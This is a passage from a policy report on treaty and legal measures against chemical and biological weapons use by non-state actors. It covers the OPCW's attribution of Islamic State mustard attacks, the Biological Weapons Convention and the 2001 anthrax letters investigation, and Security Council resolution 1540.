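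Those totals are a poor guide to how often each side attacked, because the OPCW team chose incidents partly for their severity and partly for the amount of reliable evidence already available. CSIS cites a much larger count, compiled by the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, of at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria. The institute attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government, which joined the treaty in 2013, and the rest to the Islamic State. The count excludes Iraq, where the authorities blamed the Islamic State for a series of mustard attacks between 2015 and 2017.

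The investigation of the second Marea attack shows how much evidence such a finding requires. The Islamic State was besieging the town, which other rebels held, and at least 18 artillery shells landed there that morning. The OPCW (2024) identified 11 people by name whose symptoms fitted exposure to mustard. Its team reviewed 20,492 files, 29 witness statements and data on 30 samples, and searched the dark web for the group's own discussions of chemical weapons. It then considered who else could have been responsible. The impurities in the mustard did not match Syria's declared stockpile or the product of Iraq's former state programme, which made it extremely unlikely that the group had used captured weapons. Syrian and Russian officials had accused another jihadist group, Jabhat al-Nusra, of using toxic chemicals, but it had already left the area. The shells could have travelled at most 15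 kilometres, and the team found no credible sign that anyone within that distance except the Islamic State could make or fire such weapons.

The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Islamic State units had fired the shells. This is the usual standard for international fact-finding and is lower than a criminal court's. The team could not establish which unit had fired the shells or who had ordered the attack. It did identify which of the group's committees ran the programme, and L'Orient Today reported that the OPCW had identified four individuals as perpetrators but did not name them.

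CSIS argues that deterrence depends on attribution, since nobody can punish an unknown attacker. The finding on the second Marea attack took eight and a half years, by which time the Islamic State had lost its territory. An earlier finding had no visible effect either. In August 2016 the joint mechanism blamed the group for the first Marea attack, and about three weeks later the group used mustard at Um-Housh. Its leaders had little reason to care about such a report. In July 2015 one of their publishing houses had printed a religious justification for using any available weapon, even if it killed children. In July 2016 their executive committee offered a reward of ten silver coins for using a chemical weapon, which suggests that the leaders wanted their commanders to use chemical weapons more often.

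### Materials, territory and the end of the programme

The Islamic State made its own mustard, mostly in territory it controlled. The OPCW team received credible information that the group set up a research team at the University of Mosul in 2015. A committee for military manufacturing converted warehouses, schools and private houses into workshops, and one site at Tal Afar in northern Iraq made only mustard. The group could move people and chemicals freely between Iraq and Syria because it held both sides of the border. The chemical evidence makes it unlikely that the mustard came from Al-Muthanna, Iraq's old chemical weapons complex, which the group captured in 2014. It could get chlorine and other ordinary materials from stocks that industry and public utilities had left in the cities it took.

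Licences and supplier checks apply when chemicals are sold, so a group that captures them in a warehouse avoids both. Export licensing may still have restricted what the Islamic State could import, though the OPCW's findings do not show how much it depended on imports.

Because the Islamic State held territory, it did not need to hide from the police, which had been the greatest constraint on Aum Shinrikyo. Making chemical weapons was still technically difficult. CSIS doubts that the group's mustard was as pure as the traditional military product, and the OPCW's experts also found it impure. The Islamic State had a university, a bureaucracy and, in some places, years of undisturbed work, yet it produced a cruder weapon than armies had used a century before. This supports the view that the skill required is a real barrier, although it also shows that a group can acquire enough skill to injure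 people repeatedly.

Military defeat ended the programme. American forces captured one of its senior specialists in early 2016, and US-led coalition aircraft bombed production sites. Iraqi forces then retook Mosul in July 2017 and Tal Afar in August. The last documented mustard attacks also date from 2017. The group continued to fight as an underground insurgency, but nobody has documented a comparable chemical campaign since. Loss of motive is a poor explanation, because the group's ideology had not changed. It had lost its workshops and many of its specialists, and its members were again hiding from the authorities. The case therefore suggests that government control of territory matters a great deal, even where the government's chemical weapons law has had no effect of its own.

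### Investigating where no government is in control

The OPCW's powers depend on governments. When one member requests a challenge inspection in another, the Executive Council can block it only by a three-quarters majority of its members. But the inspected state must still bring the inspectors to the site, and in 2015 the Syrian government could not have safely taken anyone to a workshop in Islamic State territory.

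The team that investigated the Marea attack used interviews, satellite images, captured documents and laboratory data, including data on three samples that a third party had collected in the town eight days after the attack. The Syrian government gave the team little help. It did not answer a request for cooperation in February 2023, and when it wrote in December it ignored the team's specific questions. Yet Syrian diplomats had told the Executive Council in November 2015 that the Islamic State had used chemical weapons in Marea. The government probably objected to the team more than to this finding, since the team's earlier reports had all blamed government forces. Syria accepted the team's mandate only in February 2025, two months after rebels had overthrown the government.

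The team can name a private group as a perpetrator. The convention does not define "non-state actor", but the OPCW reasons that the ban on using chemical weapons applies to everyone and that the members' 2018 decision covers individuals and groups as well as governments. However, the team cannot decide that anyone is criminally liable or make a final finding that a state has broken the convention. It passes its evidence to a separate UN body that prepares cases for national and international courts.

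The team's mandate also ends at the Syrian border. The mustard used in the Iraqi town of Taza in March 2016 was very similar to that used in Marea, but the team could use the Taza attack only for comparison, and Iraq investigated it separately. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General told members that they would have to decide case by case whether to identify perpetrators in any other country. On allegations from the civil war in Sudan, the Director-General said that the secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative". For an alleged attack in territory that no State Party controls, the Verification Annex requires the OPCW to cooperate closely with the UN Secretary-General and to lend its resources if asked. This gives investigators a legal basis for their work, but it does not give them physical access to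 territory held by an armed group.

An allegation from Yemen raises the same problem. In October 2026 local authorities in the city of Taiz accused the Houthis, an armed movement that rules much of the country's north, of using chemical weapons. They asked for a UN investigation (Wahab, 2026, *Houthis suspected of using chemical weapons in Taiz*). Government forces described suffocation and loss of consciousness among civilians, according to The National's *Yemen investigating 'toxic substances' allegedly used by Houthis in Taiz* (2026). The allegation is unproven. Yemen belongs to the convention, so its government can ask the OPCW for technical help with its own inquiry, but the OPCW has no standing mandate to identify who was responsible.

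### The 2017 decision on non-state actors

The Executive Council adopted its decision on non-state actors on 13 October 2017, three months after the fall of Mosul. The Council called the making and use of chemical weapons by such actors "a fundamental threat to the object and purpose of the Convention". It urged members without adequate criminal laws to pass them and extend them to their nationals abroad. It also encouraged members to check whether they could prosecute people who had indirectly helped with an attack, to assist one another's investigations and to share information about cases. Governments must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they seize from a private group under the treaty's normal procedures.

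The decision gave the OPCW more to do but created few new duties for its members. The Council mostly "urges", "encourages" and "requests", and where it refers to obligations, it restates those in Articles VI and VII. The decision confirmed that a member can ask for emergency help after an attack by a private group as well as by a state, and it told the secretariat to look for ways to help governments prosecute offenders. It did not give the OPCW power to investigate a private group without a government's request.

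The secretariat has responded mainly with legal advice and training. In the year to February 2026, it reviewed draft laws from five countries, including Namibia and the Netherlands, and taught customs officers to recognise suspicious shipments. It has also been drafting "Know Your Customer" guidelines to help chemical sellers avoid supplying people with illicit purposes. These are meant chiefly for small and medium-sized firms and for countries with few resources. Smaller suppliers could well be the first to notice a group like Aum, but the guidelines are voluntary, and the OPCW has not yet published evidence of how firms use them.

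### Is full implementation enough?

The OPCW's general position on terrorism dates from 2001. *Non-State Actors and Chemical Terrorism* (2024) recounts that the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters in the United States prompted the Director-General to analyse which parts of the convention applied to terrorists. That December the Executive Council concluded that full implementation of the convention was "in itself a contribution to global anti-terrorist efforts". The OPCW still bases its work on this principle.

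There is a good argument that the Chemical Weapons Convention helps keep chemical weapons from terrorists. They cannot steal a state's chemical weapons once the state has destroyed them, and police can act against a workshop early if making the agent is already a crime. Syria offers some support for the first point. An international operation finished shipping the country's declared stockpile out in June 2014, just as the Islamic State was expanding. Nobody can know whether the group would otherwise have captured part of it, but a stockpile in the middle of a civil war would have been an obvious target.

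Syria also shows that incomplete implementation can leave possible weapons material unaccounted for. Of 26 questions that the OPCW had raised about the country's declarations, 19 were still open in March 2026, and more than 100 sites may have been connected to the old programme. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said the cylinders had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard, where inspectors found what may have been parts of them. The OPCW calls the risk of such material reaching non-state actors acute. Meanwhile, the United States has stopped funding efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

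Critics reply that even full implementation would leave a treaty built around states. CSIS argues that large military programmes shaped the regime and that its methods are poorly suited to small-scale attacks. The treaty's penalties are also designed for states. According to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019), the Executive Council can ask a member that breaks the rules to correct the violation by a deadline. If the member fails to do so, the full membership can suspend some of its rights under the treaty and, in serious cases, recommend collective measures against it. Either body can refer a grave case to the UN Security Council, which alone can authorise force. The Islamic State had no rights under the treaty to lose, and suspending Iraq's would have punished a government that was fighting the group.

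This criticism can go too far, because the treaty's record against states in Syria was no better. The Syrian government was a member, attended the OPCW's meetings and was subject to all of these penalties, yet it still carried out most of the attacks. Russia used its Security Council veto to shield it. Trapp writes that the system had worked well before Syria, mostly in cases where members had fallen behind on their obligations and accepted help. Extending the same penalties to private groups would therefore achieve little by itself. Someone with the means and the will has to stop a determined user, and an army did so in the case of the Islamic State.

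The OPCW's position is most convincing for countries where the government is in control but the law is missing or weak. Japan in 1994 was one, and some of the 62 members that had not reported all seven measures by March 2026 may be others. By contrast, Iraq's laws made no practical difference to the workshops in Mosul in 2015.

National criminal laws can still matter afterwards. The people who ran the Islamic State's programme and survived may now be in prison, in hiding or back in their home countries. A government that has extended its criminal law to nationals abroad can charge a returning citizen with making chemical weapons if it has evidence, which could come from the files of the Marea investigation. In July 2025, 61 members of the Convention had not yet reported full legislation of this kind.

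## The Biological Weapons Convention and the 2001 anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. The United States had belonged to the BWC since 1975 and had made biological weapons a crime for private persons in 1990. Unlike Iraq in 2015, it also controlled all of its territory. The case therefore shows how much a treaty can do to constrain a private person in a country with both such a law and a working police force.

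### What Articles III and IV require

Article III forbids a State Party to transfer biological agents, toxins, weapons or related equipment, directly or indirectly, "to any recipient whatsoever", which plainly includes a private group. It also forbids assisting, encouraging or inducing others to obtain them, but here the text names only states, groups of states and international organisations.

Summaries usually merge the article's bans on transfer and on assistance. For example, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that serves the treaty, describes the article as a ban on helping "anyone else". Members have moved towards this reading at the review conferences they hold about every five years, where they have agreed that the article covers recipients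 at the international, national and subnational levels. The difference between the two bans could matter if an official gave a terrorist cell only advice, because advice is hard to describe as a transfer of an agent or equipment, and a cell is neither a state nor an international organisation.

Article III also affects companies that sell biological materials. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), several review conferences have called for national export controls that allow a transfer to any recipient only if the intended use is permitted. Review conferences have also warned members not to use the article to restrict peaceful trade, and governments have argued for decades about which export controls do that.

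The convention covers private persons mainly through Article IV, which requires each member to do whatever is needed to "prohibit and prevent" the making, acquiring or keeping of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, explains in CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025) that this duty covers all activity in a country, including work that the government neither owns nor runs.

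A government can prohibit biological weapons by passing a statute, but to prevent their development it also has to know which laboratories exist and what they hold. Guthrie notes that countries have hosted companies that were supplying weapons programmes without the authorities' knowledge. The treaty does not specify how much prevention is enough, or whether one successful attack puts a state in breach. A single attack probably does not, since in 2007 the International Court of Justice interpreted a similar duty in the Genocide Convention as requiring a serious effort but not success.

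Article IV is also less specific than its counterpart in the Chemical Weapons Convention, since it does not mention criminal penalties or require states to extend their laws to citizens abroad. More than twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, Pearson and Sims reported in *National Implementation Measures* (1998) that only some members had passed laws under Article IV. They thought Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo had shown why penal legislation mattered, although Japan's law against biological weapons had not led anyone to discover the group's failed biological programme.

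### No inspectors and no standard for national laws

The BWC has no inspectorate. Its support unit, which had four staff members in 2025, organises meetings, helps governments with their paperwork and maintains databases. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found in *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) that each member has so far relied on its own resources to judge whether the others comply. A country with a large intelligence service can attempt this, but most members have little chance of detecting a secret programme abroad.

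The BWC's members also haven't agreed on what an adequate national law contains. The OPCW scores every country against seven measures, while the BWC lets each government decide what is necessary. A UN guide to implementing the treaty offers suggestions, but UNODA states in it that the guide has no formal status and adds no obligations. Even research on verification tends to leave out national laws. In a primer on verifying the treaty, for example, UNIDIR (2023) looked only at the ban on developing, producing and stockpiling weapons, and not at Article IV.

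This makes it hard to state how many members have implementing laws, and the Convention has no official figure comparable to the OPCW's. UNIDIR and VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft such legislation, opened a public database of national measures in 2023, and UNIDIR's *Taking Stock of Biological Weapons Convention National Implementation* (2024) describes a meeting on the trends in it. But any count depends on which laws are considered sufficient. A general criminal code that punishes poisoning might qualify under one definition but not under another that also requires laboratory licences.

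In 1986 members agreed to exchange information about themselves every year, on forms that now cover high-risk laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and national legislation. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study of these reports, notes that they are not legally binding and that no more than half of the members sent one in any year before 2021. Participation has since risen to a record 113 members, about 60 per cent, according to the support unit, which had received another 108 reports by 12 September 2025. However, the treaty gives nobody the job of compiling or analysing the reports, so a government can describe its laws without anyone checking the description.

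The support unit's figures for the Middle East suggest that governments there, like OPCW members, find some of these tasks much easier than others. Eighteen of the region's 19 members had named a national contact point by September 2025, but only two countries there sent a report on their compliance to the 2022 review conference.

### The verification protocol and its collapse

Governments tried to add inspections to the treaty in the 1990s. They had learned that the Soviet Union had run an enormous secret weapons programme while a member, and UN inspectors were uncovering another programme in Iraq. In 1994 a special conference of the members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete compromise text of about 200 pages.

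Under this text, members would have had to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other facilities. A new international organisation would have sent inspectors on short, pre-announced visits to declared facilities chosen at random. It could also have asked a government to clarify a doubtful declaration and, on request, investigated a suspected violation. The text was modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its routine visits would have been less intrusive.

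On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would change that. Some other governments had reservations, but none had rejected the whole approach. The Americans argued that the protocol would catch hardly any cheats, because ordinary laboratories and breweries use much of the same equipment as a weapons programme, and a cheating government would leave the site off its declaration. They also feared that inspectors would learn secrets from honest members. An inspector at a biodefence laboratory might discover which diseases the army could not yet protect its soldiers against, and one at a drug company might see a valuable production process. The Americans also objected that the protocol could weaken export controls, since some countries wanted it to limit the right to refuse sales.

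Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims responded within weeks in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. They argued that Washington had compared the protocol with a perfect system, when the real alternative was a treaty with no binding declarations or visits. A cheating state, they said, would have a harder time if it had to file a consistent declaration each year and defend it to visiting specialists. They also thought the draft protected secrets well enough, because the host country would have kept a large say over what visitors could see. Other supporters pointed out that American negotiators had pressed to weaken the visits that their government then dismissed as too weak.

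The Americans had the stronger argument about detection, because a random visit to declared sites would have been unlikely to uncover a programme as carefully hidden as the Soviet one. But the critics were right that a system can be useful without catching every violator. The fear for company secrets also looks exaggerated, because chemical companies had already been admitting OPCW inspectors for four years. Both sides were thinking almost entirely of governments when the first anthrax letters were mailed, eight weeks after Mahley's speech.

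### The letters and the investigation

The first letters were postmarked in New Jersey on 18 September 2001 and went to news organisations. Two more followed on 9 October, addressed to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The letters made 17 people ill and killed five others: a newspaper photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Several of the victims had never been near the people named on the envelopes, and the woman in Connecticut probably breathed in spores from mail that had passed through the same sorting equipment as the letters.

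Laboratories soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which a limited number of institutions used to test vaccines. This pointed towards someone with access to a laboratory, but not to any particular person. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators interviewed more than 10,000 people on six continents and carried out 80 searches.

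Investigators spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick in Maryland, who had nothing to do with the letters. The Attorney General publicly called him a "person of interest" in 2002, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement with him worth about $5.8 million. By then the FBI had turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the same institute for many years and had helped the FBI examine material from one of the letters. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges against him. The Department of Justice closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

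No court tested that conclusion. The department's case rested on a flask of spores in Ivins's care, his unusually long evenings in the secure laboratory shortly before the letters were postmarked, a sample it believed he had falsified, and his troubled mental state. It had no confession or witness, and searches found no anthrax in his house or cars. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent.

### How far the science supported the FBI

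The flask was the most important physical evidence. Some of the bacteria in the letters grew into unusual-looking colonies, which microbiologists traced to small genetic changes. The FBI gathered more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories in the United States and abroad and had them tested for four of these changes. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced all eight to the flask at Fort Detrick, known as RMR-1029.

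At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences' research council reviewed this work and published *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* in 2011. The committee found the genetic results consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but it thought the Department of Justice had overstated the link. The same genetic changes might have arisen separately in another culture. The sampling instructions also left room for laboratories to collect samples differently, so a rare variant could have been present in a culture but absent from the sample. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, added that the FBI had not properly measured the uncertainty in its genetic tests.

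The committee did not examine the rest of the police evidence or give an opinion on Ivins's guilt. Even without the committee's doubts about it, the flask would not identify a culprit, because more than a hundred people may have had access to it or to material taken from it. The FBI said it had ruled the others out by ordinary detective work. Its case against Ivins is plausible but unproven. There is much stronger support for the more general claim that the attack began with someone who had access to a laboratory's anthrax, because the Ames strain was rare outside laboratories.

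### Could a treaty inspection have found the sender?

Suppose the FBI was right and the protocol had been in force by 2000 with the United States as a member. The United States would almost certainly have declared Fort Detrick, since it already named the site in its yearly reports as part of its biodefence programme.

Visitors would have found a laboratory that kept anthrax to test vaccines, which the treaty permits. Under the general purpose criterion, anthrax kept for that purpose becomes unlawful once its keeper intends to kill someone with it. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes this criterion as the key to judging compliance, and for a state it often is. A government that wants a weapon usually leaves evidence of its purpose in budgets, buildings and military units, which inspectors can compare with its declaration. A single employee's change of purpose leaves very little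 that a visitor could see.

Stocktaking would not have helped much either. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material and ask what happened to any that is missing, but bacteria multiply, so someone can take a sample too small to noticeably change a laboratory's stocks and grow more from it. AI companies face the same difficulty, since an employee can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Inspectors visiting at random once every few years would probably also have missed the work, which the FBI says Ivins did in the evenings over a few weeks.

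The FBI had subpoenas, grand juries and years to work, and it still pursued an innocent man. An international investigation after the attack would have had less power. Inspections of the kind governments have proposed for the BWC would therefore have been very unlikely to find the sender, before or after the letters were mailed.

Inspectors could have helped more modestly by checking how the laboratory controlled its own staff. They might have asked who could enter the secure rooms alone, who reviewed the entry records and how the army assessed its scientists' fitness for the work. Guthrie argues, in the 2025 account, that routine visits give governments a reason to keep their national controls rigorous. This might have helped at Fort Detrick. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists under Gregory Saathoff read Ivins's medical records with a court's permission. Its report, released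 in 2011, concluded that his history should have kept him from working with such agents. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, and the records were confidential, but his employer was far better placed than a foreign inspector to ask about them.

### American controls on dangerous microbes

The rules on who could hold dangerous microbes came from American law and owed more to an earlier case. In May 1995, two months after the attack on the Tokyo subway, an Ohio laboratory worker named Larry Wayne Harris, who had ties to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection, a large supplier of microbes to researchers, which sent them. An employee grew suspicious when Harris telephoned about the delivery, and the police recovered the vials unopened. Prosecutors found that no law forbade him to own plague bacteria. The 1990 statute punished possession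 only for use as a weapon, so they would have had to prove that he intended such use. Harris pleaded guilty to fraud in placing the order and received probation.

Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From April 1997, laboratories that sent or received a listed agent, called a "select agent" in American law, had to register. A supplier could therefore no longer mail plague bacteria to a stranger just because the order came on a letterhead. The rule did not apply to laboratories that only kept agents they already had, so when the anthrax letters arrived, the government had no complete list of the places that held anthrax.

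The letters led Congress to regulate possession as well. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to hold a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify, which applies the general purpose criterion to possession. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the owner planned an attack. The act also barred certain people, including convicted felons, from possessing listed agents. A 2002 law required every laboratory with a listed agent to register and secure it, and required the FBI to check everyone with access against criminal, immigration and other records.

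These rules would have stopped Harris, or at least made it possible to convict him of something more serious than fraud. But Ivins kept his access to anthrax for years after the 2002 law, because he had no criminal record and did not fall into any of the other forbidden categories. The government addressed this weakness only after his death. Its 2012 rules require laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards. Staff must also know how to report worrying behaviour by colleagues.

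Continuing assessment is the control best suited to the insider problem, although it depends on supervisors noticing something and being willing to act. Tighter rules can also make research less efficient. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias and colleagues, 2010) found that research on two listed agents continued to grow after 2002 but produced two to five times fewer papers per dollar of funding. Some of that drop may reflect how quickly the money arrived.

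American rules apply only to American laboratories. A person who cannot get a culture in one country may find one in another, or may try to order the genetic material from a company that sells synthetic DNA. This is a reason for every country to have comparable rules, and Article IV is broad enough to require them. In November 2001, President George W. Bush proposed that members pass strict criminal laws, ease extradition and supervise dangerous microbes more closely. But at the review conference the next month, his government also tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. When members met again, they agreed only to hold annual discussions. The first, in 2003, covered national laws and the security of microbes but created no obligations. The following year, the Security Council gave all states a parallel duty to legislate.

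### The working group on strengthening the Convention

The members returned to verification in December 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to propose ways to strengthen the treaty. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said it had broken a 21-year deadlock. The group covers seven subjects, including verification and national laws, and decides everything by consensus, so any member can block its report. It aimed to finish by the end of 2025. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reported that the December 2025 session ended without a final report, and the group added a session in February 2026.

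By then nobody opposed creating a second group, on compliance and verification, which the Tenth Review Conference would set up in 2027. Under the October 2025 draft, this group would study declarations, visits, investigations of alleged violations and a possible permanent organisation. It would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference earlier. Even if all goes well, governments may therefore have no verification proposal to vote on until 31 years after the last one failed.

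They disagree about what such a system should check. In February 2026 the United States proposed that the new group focus on Articles I and II, which forbid members to have biological weapons and require them to destroy any they have. Many delegations objected, some because they want verification to cover international cooperation too, and others because other articles also contain prohibitions. The American proposal would leave out Article III's ban on transfers and all of Article IV, so verification would cover a government's own weapons but not its control of private persons. In August, delegates settled most of the remaining wording on the new group's agenda using language from Article I. They had still not agreed whether the group's measures could be legally binding.

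The draft's recommendations on national laws are weaker. They cover five short paragraphs, in which members "should be encouraged" to review their legislation, adopt voluntary codes of conduct and safety standards, and persuade private laboratories to follow good practice. The draft sets no deadline and has no minimum list of laws like the OPCW's. The most practical change proposed may be to enlarge the support unit from four staff to seven, since some countries lack laws only because they have few people to draft them and little parliamentary time.

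CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) followed the August negotiations day by day. By the end, the support unit calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. They had largely settled the section on yearly reports and the details of a body to review scientific developments. These agreements are provisional, and if the group fails to adopt the whole report, no government has to honour any of them.

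The unsettled passages include some of the oldest disputes, of which trade restrictions are probably the hardest. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refused export licences, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might contribute to a weapon. In August the delegates agreed one paragraph on trade by repeating what earlier review conferences had said, but left a related passage open. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an overview from a Washington non-profit, likewise describes transfer controls as deeply contested. The chair also postponed the questions of where the new bodies would need consensus and what powers the annual meeting of members would have.

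Several countries share responsibility for the delay. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, while most delegations broadly supported the draft. In August the United States questioned references to legally binding measures and opposed letting non-member donors, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for international assistance. On the last day Iran and the United States both asked for more time on the yearly reports.

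The tenth and final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Delegates had five days to finish and had still not adopted a report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to reach consensus that week and warned that artificial intelligence was making the destructive uses of biology more accessible, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he also listed the lack of any way to verify compliance among the treaty's gaps.

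Bencini had warned in August that the process could collapse without an agreement. Guthrie reported that some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum would work better, and he suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons in war. Working through the protocol might make it easier to organise investigations of alleged attacks. But it was written for armies and has no counterpart to Article IV, so it would give governments no new duty to supervise the people who work in their laboratories.

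## Security Council resolution 1540: a duty on every state to legislate

The two weapons conventions bind only the states that have joined them. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. It applies to Egypt and North Korea, which have never joined the CWC, as well as to members such as Japan. In a March 2026 speech to the Council, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan called it the "only universal, legally-binding instrument" that places this duty on all states.

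### How a resolution binds states that never ratified it

A country that joins the United Nations agrees, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions, including those the Council makes while the country has no seat there. The Council has 15 members, and a resolution passes with nine votes unless China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States vetoes it.

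Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council impose measures on all members once it has found a threat to international peace. The Council therefore opened resolution 1540 by affirming that the spread of weapons of mass destruction is such a threat. The resolution bound all members without governments having to sign it or parliaments having to approve it. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a legal briefing for Chatham House (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004), explains that Chapter VII decisions also override a state's other international obligations.

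Only part of the resolution is legally binding. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, pointed out that the first three paragraphs set out what states "shall" do, while most of the others have only political force. For example, the Council "calls upon" governments to report on their progress, so a government that never sends a report has arguably not broken a legal obligation.

The binding paragraphs, like the CWC, are addressed to governments, so a prosecutor still needs a national statute to charge a smuggler. The Philippine delegate said before the vote that the measures were directed at private persons but that states had to carry them out.

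### What the resolution requires

Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use the weapons. This closes the gap in the BWC's wording on assistance, because an official who gave a terrorist cell only advice would clearly breach the resolution.

Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and people who provide assistance or money. Unlike the CWC, the resolution does not require governments to apply these laws to their citizens abroad.

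Paragraph 3 covers materials and trade, and it creates most of the work for law-abiding companies. States must account for sensitive items, guard them, police their borders and control exports. The export rules must cover goods passing through a port on the way to a third country, as well as the banks and shippers that serve the trade. They must also include checks on the end user, the person who will finally receive the goods. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that paragraph 3 applies to items in government hands as well as private ones.

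The Council defined "related materials" as those that treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists already cover, but it did not specify the items. It encouraged governments to draw up lists where necessary. Peru and South Africa had warned that without a common list, countries would interpret the duty differently. South Africa was also worried about hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, which use many dual-use materials. Pakistan refused to let lists drawn up by small groups of exporting countries apply automatically to everyone else. As a result, an item may need a licence in one country but not in a neighbouring one.

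The resolution also covers means of delivery, which it limits to missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry the weapons. Earlier drafts referred to systems intended for that use. The narrower wording protects the ordinary trade in drones, but it probably doesn't cover a crop-spraying drone unless somebody modifies it. Twenty years later, the chair of the Council's committee on the resolution, José Javier De La Gasca of Ecuador, named agricultural drones among the technologies that private groups might exploit. He was interviewed in UNICRI's *UNSCR 1540 Compass* (2024), a journal from the UN's crime research institute.

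### From September 11 to the Khan network

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made governments take seriously the risk that a terrorist group might use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons if it could get them. Osama bin Laden had called obtaining nuclear weapons a duty, and his organisation had experimented with chemicals and toxins. The British delegate, arguing for the resolution, also cited Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo and the anthrax letters as evidence that even a small attack could be serious.

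The second motive for the resolution was the private trade in weapons technology. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, confessed on television to running a network that had sold nuclear technology to foreign governments. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center in Washington, reports that officials had worried for some years that manufacturers, shippers and brokers were supplying weapons programmes for profit. Khan's customers were states, so a rule aimed only at terrorists would not have covered him. The resolution defines non-state actors broadly enough to include commercial brokers too.

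The United States had already organised a group of countries in 2003 to intercept suspicious shipments, but membership was voluntary. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, traces the resolution to President George W. Bush's speech to the General Assembly in September 2003. The five permanent members then negotiated a draft among themselves for months, and China had a reference to interception removed. Other governments saw the text late and asked for a public debate, which took place on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote.

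### India's objection and the sponsors' answer

India supported the aim and had sponsored two General Assembly resolutions on keeping such weapons from terrorists, but it objected to the method. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), its ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, asked "who will monitor the monitors?" and complained that the Council was both defining the rules for the whole world and supervising how states applied them.

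Five days later, Nambiar wrote in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (2004) that the Charter did not give the Council "legislative and treaty-making powers". India would not accept outside standards on matters for its own parliament if they conflicted with its constitution or national interests. It also refused any obligation arising from treaties it had not joined, in practice mainly the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

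Several governments shared the concern. Pakistan asked why a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes should oversee other countries' weapons controls, and disputed that the threat was imminent. Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national parliaments. Algeria backed the resolution but agreed that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate, and asked for a later treaty.

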